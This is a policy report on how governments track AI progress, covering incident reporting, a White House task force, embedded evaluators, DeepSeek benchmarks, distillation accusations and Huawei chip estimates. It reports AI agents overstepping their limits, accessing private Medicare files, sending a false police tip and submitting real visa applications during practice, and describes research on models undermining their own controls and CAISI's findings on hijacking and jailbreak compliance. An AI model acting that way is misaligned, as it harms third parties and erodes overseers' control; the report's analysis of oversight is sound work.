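Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release, which probably limits the value of their findings. If their testers discover a dangerous capability, they can warn the company and their own government, but someone else must have the legal power to act. In the earlier chip example, information and authority together were worth much more than either alone. CAISI and UK AISI have given their governments more information but not much new authority.

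### How quickly do governments hear about incidents?

Reports of AI systems acting without instructions have had a more visible effect on governments. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data accessed three government websites, including private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, it sent the notice to a low-level public email inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier.

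The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It plans mandatory safety standards, a regulator that can test models, and time limits for reporting harm. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. The prime minister called the incident minor, and HeadTopics says it broke no existing law. The link between the information and the decision is well documented here, although the new rules are not yet in place.

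A reporting deadline could have shortened only part of the delay. American and European deadlines start when the company discovers or confirms an incident, so none would have applied during the first delay, from June to August. The second delay began when OpenAI found out and lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August that was. California's 15-day limit might have shortened it, but only if the incident qualified, and the report would have gone to California. A company can shorten the first delay only by watching its agents closely enough to notice what they have done.

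Anthropic took about as long to notice an incident in the United States. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained about the delay, most of which passed before anyone at the company knew.

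The legal definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain events that cause death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Many early warnings would fall outside this definition. Between May and August 2026, for example, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department when it was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report.

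Federal guidance is much broader. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. Hoefer explains that their "control incident" covers an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also ask companies to share near-misses. But Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) confirms that the practices are voluntary. Companies can therefore ignore the federal definition, which would catch many warnings that California's binding definition misses.

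Companies that avoid writing down dangers for fear of lawsuits may also write less candid incident reports. The fear has some basis, since California sued OpenAI in November and its attorney general alleged that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. That should encourage early reports, although too much protection would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

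A government would learn little about AI progress from even a perfect system of incident reports. A company could automate most of its research without any agent breaking its instructions, and it would then have no incidents to report.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House task force on AI now has the job of improving federal incident reporting. Because its head, Jay Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence, the task force could help officials compare American progress with a rival's if companies give it useful data.

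The charter of the White House's AI task force calls for a review of how the government currently learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force must also assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted the charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period that makes its report due around 12 February 2027. It has also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

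It is unclear whether American companies must report incidents in the meantime. On 9 October, a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the task force described disclosure as a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that the task force's statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His remark suggests that companies did not yet have a formal duty to report.

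The task force cannot easily create one by itself. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) says that it has no statutory authority, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that new laws or rules were not discussed at its first official meeting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, will design a system through which AI companies can warn the government about incidents. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since they want good relations with the White House and some sell to the government. But a company with something embarrassing to hide has the least reason to use a voluntary system.

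Anthropic's disclosure did not prompt all of this activity. The review of incident reporting was already in the charter when the press described it in early October, before the State Department heard about the visa applications. The agencies were probably also already preparing their guidance, which they published a week after the disclosure. Anthropic's report seems to have made the issue more urgent and given officials a concrete example, a smaller effect than the Medicare case had in Australia.

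### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside an AI company and can examine models unavailable to other outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators and give them the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same.

OpenAI took a first step in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro outlines their work. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

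According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. The question about internal use is especially valuable because an outside tester who receives a finished model cannot answer it.

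UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on this access. Apollo will see only material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak only to employees OpenAI authorises. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence published with them. Apollo also negotiated the right to explain these limits publicly, so readers should at least be able to judge how much weight to give a reassuring conclusion.

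Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomes the choice of assessors and their projects but argues that the arrangement is not the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since employees don't normally need permission to choose which colleagues they talk to. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase, so access may expand later.

For a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing, what the assessments cover is a bigger problem than how much access the evaluators have. All four concern whether models are safe and controllable. As ITPro describes them, none will measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI or whether that research is speeding up. Evaluators who already have access to training runs would be well placed to start tracking both independently, but someone would have to ask them to.

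The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, adds outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines set when the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The article lists no deadline for giving an auditor's findings to the government.

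Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators inside some AI companies, and compare these evaluators to the supervisors of nuclear power and banking. American nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for the government, which decides what they look at and can act on what they find. OpenAI's assessors work under agreements with OpenAI. Officials could learn a good deal about its models from their published reports, but can't tell the assessors to look at something else.

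## What did DeepSeek's models show about China's capabilities?

American officials can't place inspectors in Chinese AI companies, so the models those companies publish are an important source of information. The best-known example is R1, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, which alarmed investors and politicians in January 2025. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese developer could get close to the best American systems with a modest training run. It was much weaker evidence about how many chips DeepSeek had, whether US export controls were working, or what Chinese developers had not released.

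### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3 and trained further to reason through a problem before answering. Both models are open-weight. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as equal to that of OpenAI's o1.

The company also published a cost. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time that V3's training took on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and assumes a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

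| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which refines the model's answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. It leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments that led to the design. It also leaves out the price of the cluster, which would have been about $61 million if each chip cost $30,000. Many people quoted the figure as the cost of R1, but it doesn't include R1's further training.

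Within those limits, the figure is believable. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its training took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or a third of an H800's peak with 16-bit numbers, which is typical. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.5 million hours using general scaling formulas. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's account of the model and its training data, and neither can rule out undisclosed training runs.

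Much of the saving came from activating only part of the model for each token, a technique that researchers had published years earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar quality, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on better chips, 11 times as many as V3. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, but Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, also 11 times as many as V3.

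An Associated Press article in The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), credits DeepSeek with being the first Chinese developer to upend global stock markets. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on 27 January 2025, apparently because investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, AI companies would buy fewer. But the cost of one training run is a poor guide to a developer's total demand for chips, and cheaper AI may attract more users.

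President Trump said the release was a wake-up call for American industry. Some agencies treated it as a security problem. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek the same month and the Commerce Department told its staff in March not to use it.

### Had export controls failed?

Critics of export controls argued that if DeepSeek could match American models with 2,048 weakened chips, limits on chip sales could not achieve much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues more cautiously that export controls can't completely prevent a country from building near-frontier models. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Supporters of the controls took that remark as proof that the controls were working.

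Critics of the export controls assumed that the chips used in the final training run were roughly all that DeepSeek needed. Supporters assumed that DeepSeek would have built something better with more chips, and that the controls stopped it from getting them. Others suspected that DeepSeek had many more chips than it disclosed, some of them smuggled. If so, the controls were failing, but the remedy would be to enforce them better, whereas the critics wanted to drop them.

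V3 was a poor test of the stricter US export rules, partly because DeepSeek could have bought its chips before those rules took effect. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US rules of October 2022. To comply, Nvidia slowed the links between chips but left their computing speed almost unchanged. The US government banned the H800 a year after the first rules, so Chinese companies had a year to buy powerful chips lawfully.

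Suppose an official thought there was a 0.5 probability that the controls were seriously slowing China down. The official might have put the probability of a model like V3 at 0.6 if the controls were working, since China had old chips to use up, and at 0.8 if they were not. After the release, the official should have lowered the probability that the controls were working from 0.5 to 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7), a small change for an event that many people treated as decisive.

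Later evidence supports a modest version of each argument. The controls have not kept Chinese developers from staying within months of the American leaders, but those developers are still short of chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says China's chip industry struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training, and Moonshot AI and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips in other countries. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas capacity.

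The US restricted remote access of this kind on 19 November 2026. A week later, Reuters reported that GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was behind schedule. The delay is weak evidence that the controls work, because the model was due in November, when the rule had barely taken effect. Some data centres already serving Chinese customers also have until February 2027 to get permission to continue. The rule may well delay GLM-5.5 further, as one of Reuters' sources expected.

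### CAISI's tests

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmark tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model did better on almost every test and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks. One American model performed as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average.

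The differences in security were larger. Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, the updated R1 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it published in May 2026, used nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

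probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

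| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

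CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched American models only two months old. DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which V4 did best, or V4 may have seen some of the public test questions, or similar ones, during training. The scores fit both explanations. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 points on the non-public PortBench, but the two benchmarks also test different skills.

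CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked those that made V4 look weak. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. However, CAISI weights each field equally, so one cyber benchmark, on which it estimated V4's score from a sample of tasks, counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks on which V4 is nearly level. Giving mathematics most of the weight would produce a smaller gap.

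A government agency that compares its own country's models with a rival's may favour its own. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary responsible for CAISI, announced the 2025 results with the words "American AI dominates" and credited President Trump's AI plan, which had ordered the tests. The agency might choose fields in which American models do well, and nobody outside can check the benchmarks it keeps private. Its political test is especially easy to criticise. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, but its summary gives no matching count for American government narratives.

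But CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In 2026 it found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most similar American model, on five of seven benchmarks, the opposite of its 2025 finding on cost. V4's weights are public, so anyone with enough chips can repeat the tests whose questions are public. The objection is a reason to want a second opinion from a body in another country, but there is no sign that the main scores are wrong.

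### How large is the gap?

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from three months to nine:

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the best models | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
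| CAISI, May 2026 | Best released Chinese and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Possible gap after new American restrictions | Up to 9 months |

The Mozilla figure and Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Opus 5.5 come from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The nine-month figure is a forecast.

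These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the category also includes American ones and excludes Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's larger Qwen 4. The figures also depend on which tasks are tested, as CAISI's scores show.

The estimated gap also depends heavily on when it is measured. Suppose each new Chinese flagship matches an American model that is five months old. The gap is five months on the day of release and grows by a month every month until the next Chinese flagship comes out. It reaches 11 months if flagships are six months apart, and 17 if they are a year apart. Two careful analysts could therefore publish very different numbers a few months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 and ninth by September, because American companies had released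 better models.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, measures the gap in performance rather than months. It puts the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's findings. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek's V4 is at most 3 points behind GPT-5.5 because both models answer nearly everything correctly.

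A gap in months is also hard to interpret because its importance depends on how the models are used. At METR's estimated rates of progress, an eight-month lead means the leader's models can complete tasks 2.2 to 4 times as long as the follower's models can. That could be decisive for finding software flaws before an opponent does, but make no difference for translating office letters.

Officials may not need a more precise estimate of the US lead over China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian's account of those conversations, reports that none of them had a clear answer. If officials would make the same choice with a lead of three months as with nine, a more precise estimate would not change that choice.

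Qian argues that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". They accept that China is behind on benchmarks, but suspect that it has a hidden advantage in talent, data or electricity. Qian gives reasons to doubt this. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. These are good answers to claims about resources, but they don't rule out the possibility that China has a strong model that nobody outside the country has seen.

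### What published models leave out

CAISI compares models that companies have released, while a government may care more about the best models that exist. The two gaps are related in a simple way:

gap between best models = gap between released models + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Benchmarks of released models can't establish the real gap between American and Chinese capabilities, because that gap also depends on how long developers in each country wait before releasing a model. If released Chinese models were eight months behind American ones, the real gap would be 13 months with an American delay of six months and a Chinese delay of one. It would be three months if the delays were reversed.

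There are two reasons to doubt that Chinese companies have much better models in reserve. They gain customers and prestige by releasing good models, and a company whose flagship model is delayed by a chip shortage is unlikely to have already finished a far stronger one. These reasons don't apply to a state laboratory that has its own chips and no customers.

A released model is also weak evidence of how many chips its developer has. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about 57 days. A company with 50,000 chips could have released the same model and reported the same training cost.

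### From the threat assessment to accusations of copying

The US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of 18 March 2026 calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment ranks China as the most capable competitor, but that would be equally true if China were three months or three years behind, so the ranking is little help to an official deciding how strict a chip rule should be. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, predicted that the assessment would put pressure on the government to reconsider research cuts and invest in AI and chip manufacturing, but its effect is hard to separate from the many other sources of the same pressure.

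On 23 April the White House offered an explanation for how China had come so close to the United States in AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training on American models' answers. American companies had already made similar accusations. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in February, and that Anthropic had linked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot to 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

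Anthropic's numbers are specific, but Anthropic is also the alleged victim and a competitor. Kratsios said the government had its own information but did not publish it in the memo. He also said that the copied models do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions against the companies but accepts that the public record did not show how much any one developer relied on copying.

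*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese developers and describes distillation as the "critical core" of their work. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide to how much distillation helped. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But copied answers are most useful in post-training, which took only about 0.2 per cent of V3's chip time, so a small amount of copied text could matter a great deal or very little.

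The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the advisory dates this copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 was available.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure "misleading" because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure does omit data, but at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, even 10 billion tokens of copied answers would cost only $150,000, which would hardly change the total. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to repeat research that American companies had paid for. Nobody has published an estimate of that saving that outsiders can check.

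American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denies this and told Chinese media that the model improved because of changes to its architecture. Neither side has released the records that would settle the dispute. A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the accusations as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Even if that unease motivated the accusations, they could still be true.

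The evidence is stronger in a separate case about stolen documents. In January 2026 a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit two Chinese companies, though his conviction was partly overturned in August. In October the State Department sanctioned his AI company and four related entities. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's reply that China's AI companies developed through long-term investment, self-reliance and open cooperation, and that trade secret theft played no part.

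The accusations have had some effect on policy. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats in April to warn other governments about copying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on 22 April that would allow sanctions and require the government to identify the companies responsible within 180 days. If Congress passes the bill, the required reports could supply some of the evidence missing from the public debate.

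American companies have meanwhile made their models harder to copy, and the new limits on remote access began at almost the same time. If Chinese progress now slows, either change could be the cause, though supporters of the accusations will probably take the slowdown as confirmation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-copying measures should mostly affect the smaller updates between flagships, while the loss of computing power should mostly affect the flagships. If he is right, seeing which type of release is delayed first may help to separate the two causes.

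### Should Washington ban Chinese models?

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the idea of banning advanced Chinese models in the United States. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), cited a report by the news site Axios that the Trump administration might do so. By mid-October, the government had not imposed a general ban or put the accused developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

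The US government banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies in an order that the Department of Homeland Security published on 20 October. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says the order had been in force since 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates it to 26 June. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on its models. China's commerce ministry objected that the order harmed Chinese companies and disregarded what the two countries' leaders had agreed. It asked Washington to use the two countries' new AI dialogue instead.

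The department's main reason was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, whose government can demand it. This applies to DeepSeek's own app and website, but not to an agency that runs the published weights on its own computers. For that case, the department relied on the possibility of malware or other weaknesses in the models. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack is relevant here, but its estimate of how far DeepSeek trails American companies is not, because a model that leaks data is unsuitable for government work however capable it is.

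## How did estimates of Huawei's chips shape the decision to sell H200s to China?

American testers can download and examine a Chinese model, but they have no similar way to find out how many AI chips China makes. When the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 to Chinese customers, it relied partly on estimates of what Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, could supply. Officials were right that one of Huawei's systems could match one of Nvidia's. But they probably greatly overestimated how many chips Huawei could supply, and they misjudged whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy H200s.

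### What officials believed in December 2025

President Trump announced on 8 December that the US would allow H200 sales to China. The next day, Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, that officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to overwhelming Huawei by selling China every kind. According to the same person, Trump concluded that selling the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance.

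A longer extract from the article, Climateer Investing's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), gives two reasons for that conclusion. Officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of linked AI chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. They also thought Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, which made the decision seem urgent.

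Besides pointing to comparable Chinese systems, the administration wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. Companies that have written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, must do a lot of work to move them to Huawei's equivalent. Sales of the H200 would also take customers from Huawei. American customers would stay about 18 months ahead, because Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. The US government would also collect its 25 per cent fee. Some officials saw the H200 as a compromise, since Nvidia had asked to sell a version of Blackwell.

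Another argument was that the earlier bans had backfired. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and that officials thought limited sales could slow that work.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2026 gives no figures for Huawei's output. Its explanation refers to American leadership in AI and the need for technological superiority, but does not mention the company. Outsiders therefore can't use the rule to check the estimates that Bloomberg's source described. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), had asked the Commerce Department to explain its evidence by 15 January, which turned out to be the day the rule took effect.

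### How many chips could Huawei make?

Six months before the decision, the government's public estimate of Huawei's output was low. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), he also warned against a false sense of security, saying China was catching up quickly.

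Others thought Huawei could make many more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites sources familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast 805,000. Nvidia gave the US government a figure of 1 million in a report that The Wire China reviewed. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

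| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity |
| Sources close to Huawei, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | Planned production |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Nvidia | 1 million | Huawei's sales of AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues | Almost 1.5 million | Chips for which Chinese factories could make the silicon |
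| IDC, counted afterwards | About 812,000 | Huawei chips shipped in China |

These figures differ partly because Huawei gets the parts of an AI chip from different places. Each 910C has two dies, the small pieces of silicon that do the computing, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of either part limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

Many of the dies came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. US rules effectively prohibit TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies through another company, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. An estimate of how many chips Chinese developers can use should include these dies, but an estimate of how many China can make in later years should not, because Huawei will run out of them. In the remarks that news outlets quoted, Kessler did not specify which he meant. If he meant only what Chinese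 factories could produce, his figure was less wrong than the shipments suggest.

Memory creates a similar problem. Patel and colleagues estimate that China imported 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month after the United States announced new memory controls on 2 December 2024, before companies had to comply. Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker. They thought CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, fewer than Huawei shipped in 2025.

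Even specialists have confused these quantities. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues give a similar figure for 2026 and a much higher one for 2025. He also describes SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 million as a count of dies, but Patel and colleagues are counting chips. They list 1 million 910Cs, which use two dies each, and almost half a million single-die 910Bs, which together would need about 2.5 million dies.

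The White House's forecast of a few million 910Cs in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the memory figures. Three million would need 24 million memory stacks, about 12 times CXMT's expected output and nearly twice the imported stockpile. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese factories could make the dies for more than 5 million 910Cs if memory supply were not a limit, so officials may have counted the dies and overlooked the memory. They may also have had secret information about smuggled memory, or expected CXMT to improve faster.

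Other forecasts for 2026 were much lower. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* mentions reports that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs that year. Nvidia, which had a commercial reason to make Huawei look strong, warned in a report that Huawei could "satisfy global AI chip demand". Yet the same report forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, would have produced only a little over 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026. The report relied on outside estimates, including SemiAnalysis's, and contained no new modelling by Nvidia.

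Officials seem to have underestimated Huawei's production in June and then overestimated it in December. Both errors were large, and the second supported the policy the administration was about to adopt. That doesn't prove that anyone chose the number to support the policy, since officials may have overcorrected after learning that their first estimate was too low.

### Why could both sides cite true figures?

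Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell chips. McGuire calculates that the best American chips have about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's best. At that ratio, 384 Huawei chips match about 77 of Nvidia's, so the two systems should perform about equally well. Moolenaar, who opposed the sale, accepted that Huawei's system was better on a single-server benchmark.

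A Chinese company that owns a CloudMatrix can therefore do roughly what an American company can do with an NVL72. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* points out that the CloudMatrix uses much more energy. China has enough electricity but is short of chips, and a CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as an NVL72. Even on McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 comparable systems from Nvidia.

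The comparison was also an odd basis for a decision about the H200, because neither system contains H200s. A single H200 is better than a single 910C. The South China Morning Post gives the 910C a TPP of 12,800, about 81 per cent of the H200's 15,832. The difference may be larger in practice. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as the H100, which is similar to the H200 but has slower memory.

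McGuire instead compares the aggregate compute that each company produces. He is a former national security official who helped design the US chip controls, and his analysis argues for keeping them. Because public estimates of Huawei's output varied, he used two cases:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
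| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

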